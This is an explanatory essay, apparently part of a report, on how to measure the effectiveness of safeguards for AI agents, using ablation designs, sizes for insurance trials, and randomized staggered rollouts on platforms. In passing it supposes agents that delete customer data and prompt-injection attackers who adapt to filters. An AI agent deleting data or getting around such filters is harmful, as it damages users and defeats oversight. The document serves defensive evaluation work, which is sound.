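Testing every combination of controls becomes impractical as the number of controls grows. Five controls have 32 combinations, and ten have 1,024. With 100 tasks run three times each, testing every combination of ten controls would take about 307,000 runs for one model. A smaller design tests no controls, all ten, each one alone, and all ten minus each one in turn. This takes 22 set-ups and 6,600 runs. If the controls mostly overlap, testing each control alone gives its largest plausible value, and removing it from the full set gives its smallest. Adding the controls one at a time, in several randomly chosen orders, would then estimate each control's average value.

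In the replay study, Frydman and colleagues also combined defences, keeping each one that worked, provided it didn't make things worse, and adding the next on top. The gains levelled off around the fourth defence, by which point the share of attack steps that succeeded had fallen by about 52 percentage points. This seems to support a short list, though a different four might have done more, because the researchers never went back to swap an early defence for a better one.

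### How many organisations would a trial need?

Replays and rebuilt incidents leave out how real people use agents, so a ranking would eventually need a trial in the field. Such trials are large because harm is rare. About 1.54 per cent of Coalition's customers make a claim in a year. To see whether a control halves that rate, researchers would give it to a random half of the participants and compare claims after a year. The standard formula for the size of each group is:

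n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the claim rates without and with the control. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.0154 and p₂ = 0.0077, n comes to about 3,000 organisations per group, in which you would expect about 46 claims without the control and 23 with it. Smaller effects need far more:

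| True effect of the control | Organisations per group |
|---|---|
| Halves claims | 3,000 |
| Cuts claims by a quarter | 14,000 |
| Cuts claims by a tenth | 95,000 |

The last row shows roughly what a study would need to detect a benefit the size of the one Ho and colleagues measured for phishing training, if claims fell by the same proportion as clicks.

A large insurer could run the trial in the first row. It can't order customers to install the control, but it could offer it free to a random half of them and compare claims between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't. If only half of the customers offered the control accepted, a control that halves claims would cut that group's claims by a quarter, so the trial would need 14,000 organisations per group instead of 3,000.

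Harm from agents is much harder to measure this way. If agents cause one claim in 50, a trial would need about 150,000 organisations per group to detect a halving of those claims, which is more than any cyber insurer is likely to insure.

### What platforms could do

The companies that run agent platforms have far more data, because they can count tasks instead of customers. If one task in 10,000 ends in harm, detecting that a control halves the rate takes about 470,000 tasks per group. Tasks from the same customer tend to go wrong together, so each one adds less information. With 100 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the test needs about 940,000 tasks per group. A platform that handles a million tasks a day would reach that number for both groups in about two days.

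Platforms also release new features gradually, and they could turn a gradual release into an experiment by randomizing which accounts get the feature first. An operator could sort accounts into four groups at random and switch a safeguard on for one more group each week. In the second week, two groups have it and two don't. If a better model or a new attack arrives that week, it affects all four groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Every account has the safeguard by the fourth week, so none goes without it for long.

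The random sorting is essential. If volunteers or small customers get the safeguard first, the comparison has the same confounding as the insurance data.

Platforms can't see all the harm, though. If an agent deleted a table on the customer's own server, the platform's logs would show only that a command ran successfully. The operator would have to look for traces, such as a request to restore a backup soon afterwards, or ask a random sample of customers what went wrong.

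Attackers are a more serious problem for this method. While a filter protects a quarter of accounts, attackers can target the others and have little reason to work around it. Once every account has the filter, they have a strong reason to adapt, so the gap between the groups during the rollout overstates the benefit after full release. A staggered rollout should therefore give a better estimate for accidents than for injection, and the operator should follow it with regular tests in which attackers try to beat the filter.

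Results also go out of date. Canopius' *Using Threat Intelligence to Assess the Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, an insurer's analysis of 20,812 observations of attack techniques from 2019 to 2023, found that the protection from insurers' minimum required controls fell significantly over the period. Controls also become less effective inside organisations. One practitioner told Axon and colleagues that a control that works fully on the day you install it almost certainly won't a few months later. A ranking of agent controls should therefore be dated, name the models it covers, and be redone after major model releases.

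### Who could hold the data?

No single organisation has everything the procedure needs:

| | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Claims, and customers who made none | Uninsured losses, and most details of what the agent did |
| Agent platforms | Every task and which safeguards were on | Harm outside the platform, and data from competitors |
| Regulators | The power to require reports | Data on ordinary harmless use, unless they ask for it |

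Insurers learn only what they ask on their forms. Axon and colleagues compared 24 British and American insurance forms from 2017 with their survey and found that the forms seldom mentioned the controls that practitioners rated most effective. To learn about agents, an insurer would have to ask whether a customer's agents can delete data or make payments, and whether a person must approve those actions. It would also have to record which claims an agent caused, which most insurers can't yet do.

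Woods and Seymour describe a trade-off between questionnaires, which rely on people's answers, and outside scans, which cover only part of a network. Agent platforms could avoid it because they can record the actual settings for every task.

However, platforms have good reasons to keep those records private. Task logs contain customers' code, emails and business secrets. A company that publishes its harm rate will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, and a victim's lawyers might use the figures in court. A list of customers who run agents without safeguards would also help attackers.

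Most of these objections apply much less to counts than to logs. Each month, a platform could report the number of tasks and the number of harms of each type, split by which safeguards were on. This would be enough to calculate relative risks and preventable shares without identifying any customer. An outside body could combine the counts from several platforms and publish only the totals, so that no single company's rate was made public. The companies would first have to agree on definitions of a harm and a task, or the combined figures would mean very little.

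A company could still manipulate combined counts by defining a harm narrowly or searching for harms half-heartedly. An auditor could check for this by looking for harm in a random sample of the tasks reported as harmless.

Incident reports would show how the harm happened, which counts can't. Kumar and colleagues left the agent's level of access and the size of the financial loss out of their main analysis because too few sources reported them. A useful report form would include both, along with whether there was an attacker, which safeguards were on, and whether each one worked, failed or never came into play. It should also cover near misses, such as a deletion that a confirmation step stopped, because those are the cases in which a control succeeded.

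A regulator could make reporting compulsory, but the data would depend on who had to report. The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches, is by its own account skewed towards organisations covered by disclosure laws. If only banks and hospitals had to report harm from agents, agents would appear to harm mostly banks and hospitals. If reporting were voluntary, companies would have little reason to report their failures, because they get no credit for honesty. A regulator could offset this by promising not to use a voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it.

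A single platform could run a smaller test without a regulator or an agreement between rivals. It could stagger the rollout of a confirmation step across accounts and publish the harm rates with and without it, along with the number of tasks behind each rate. Operators already have to decide which accounts get a new safeguard first, and choosing the order at random adds very little work.
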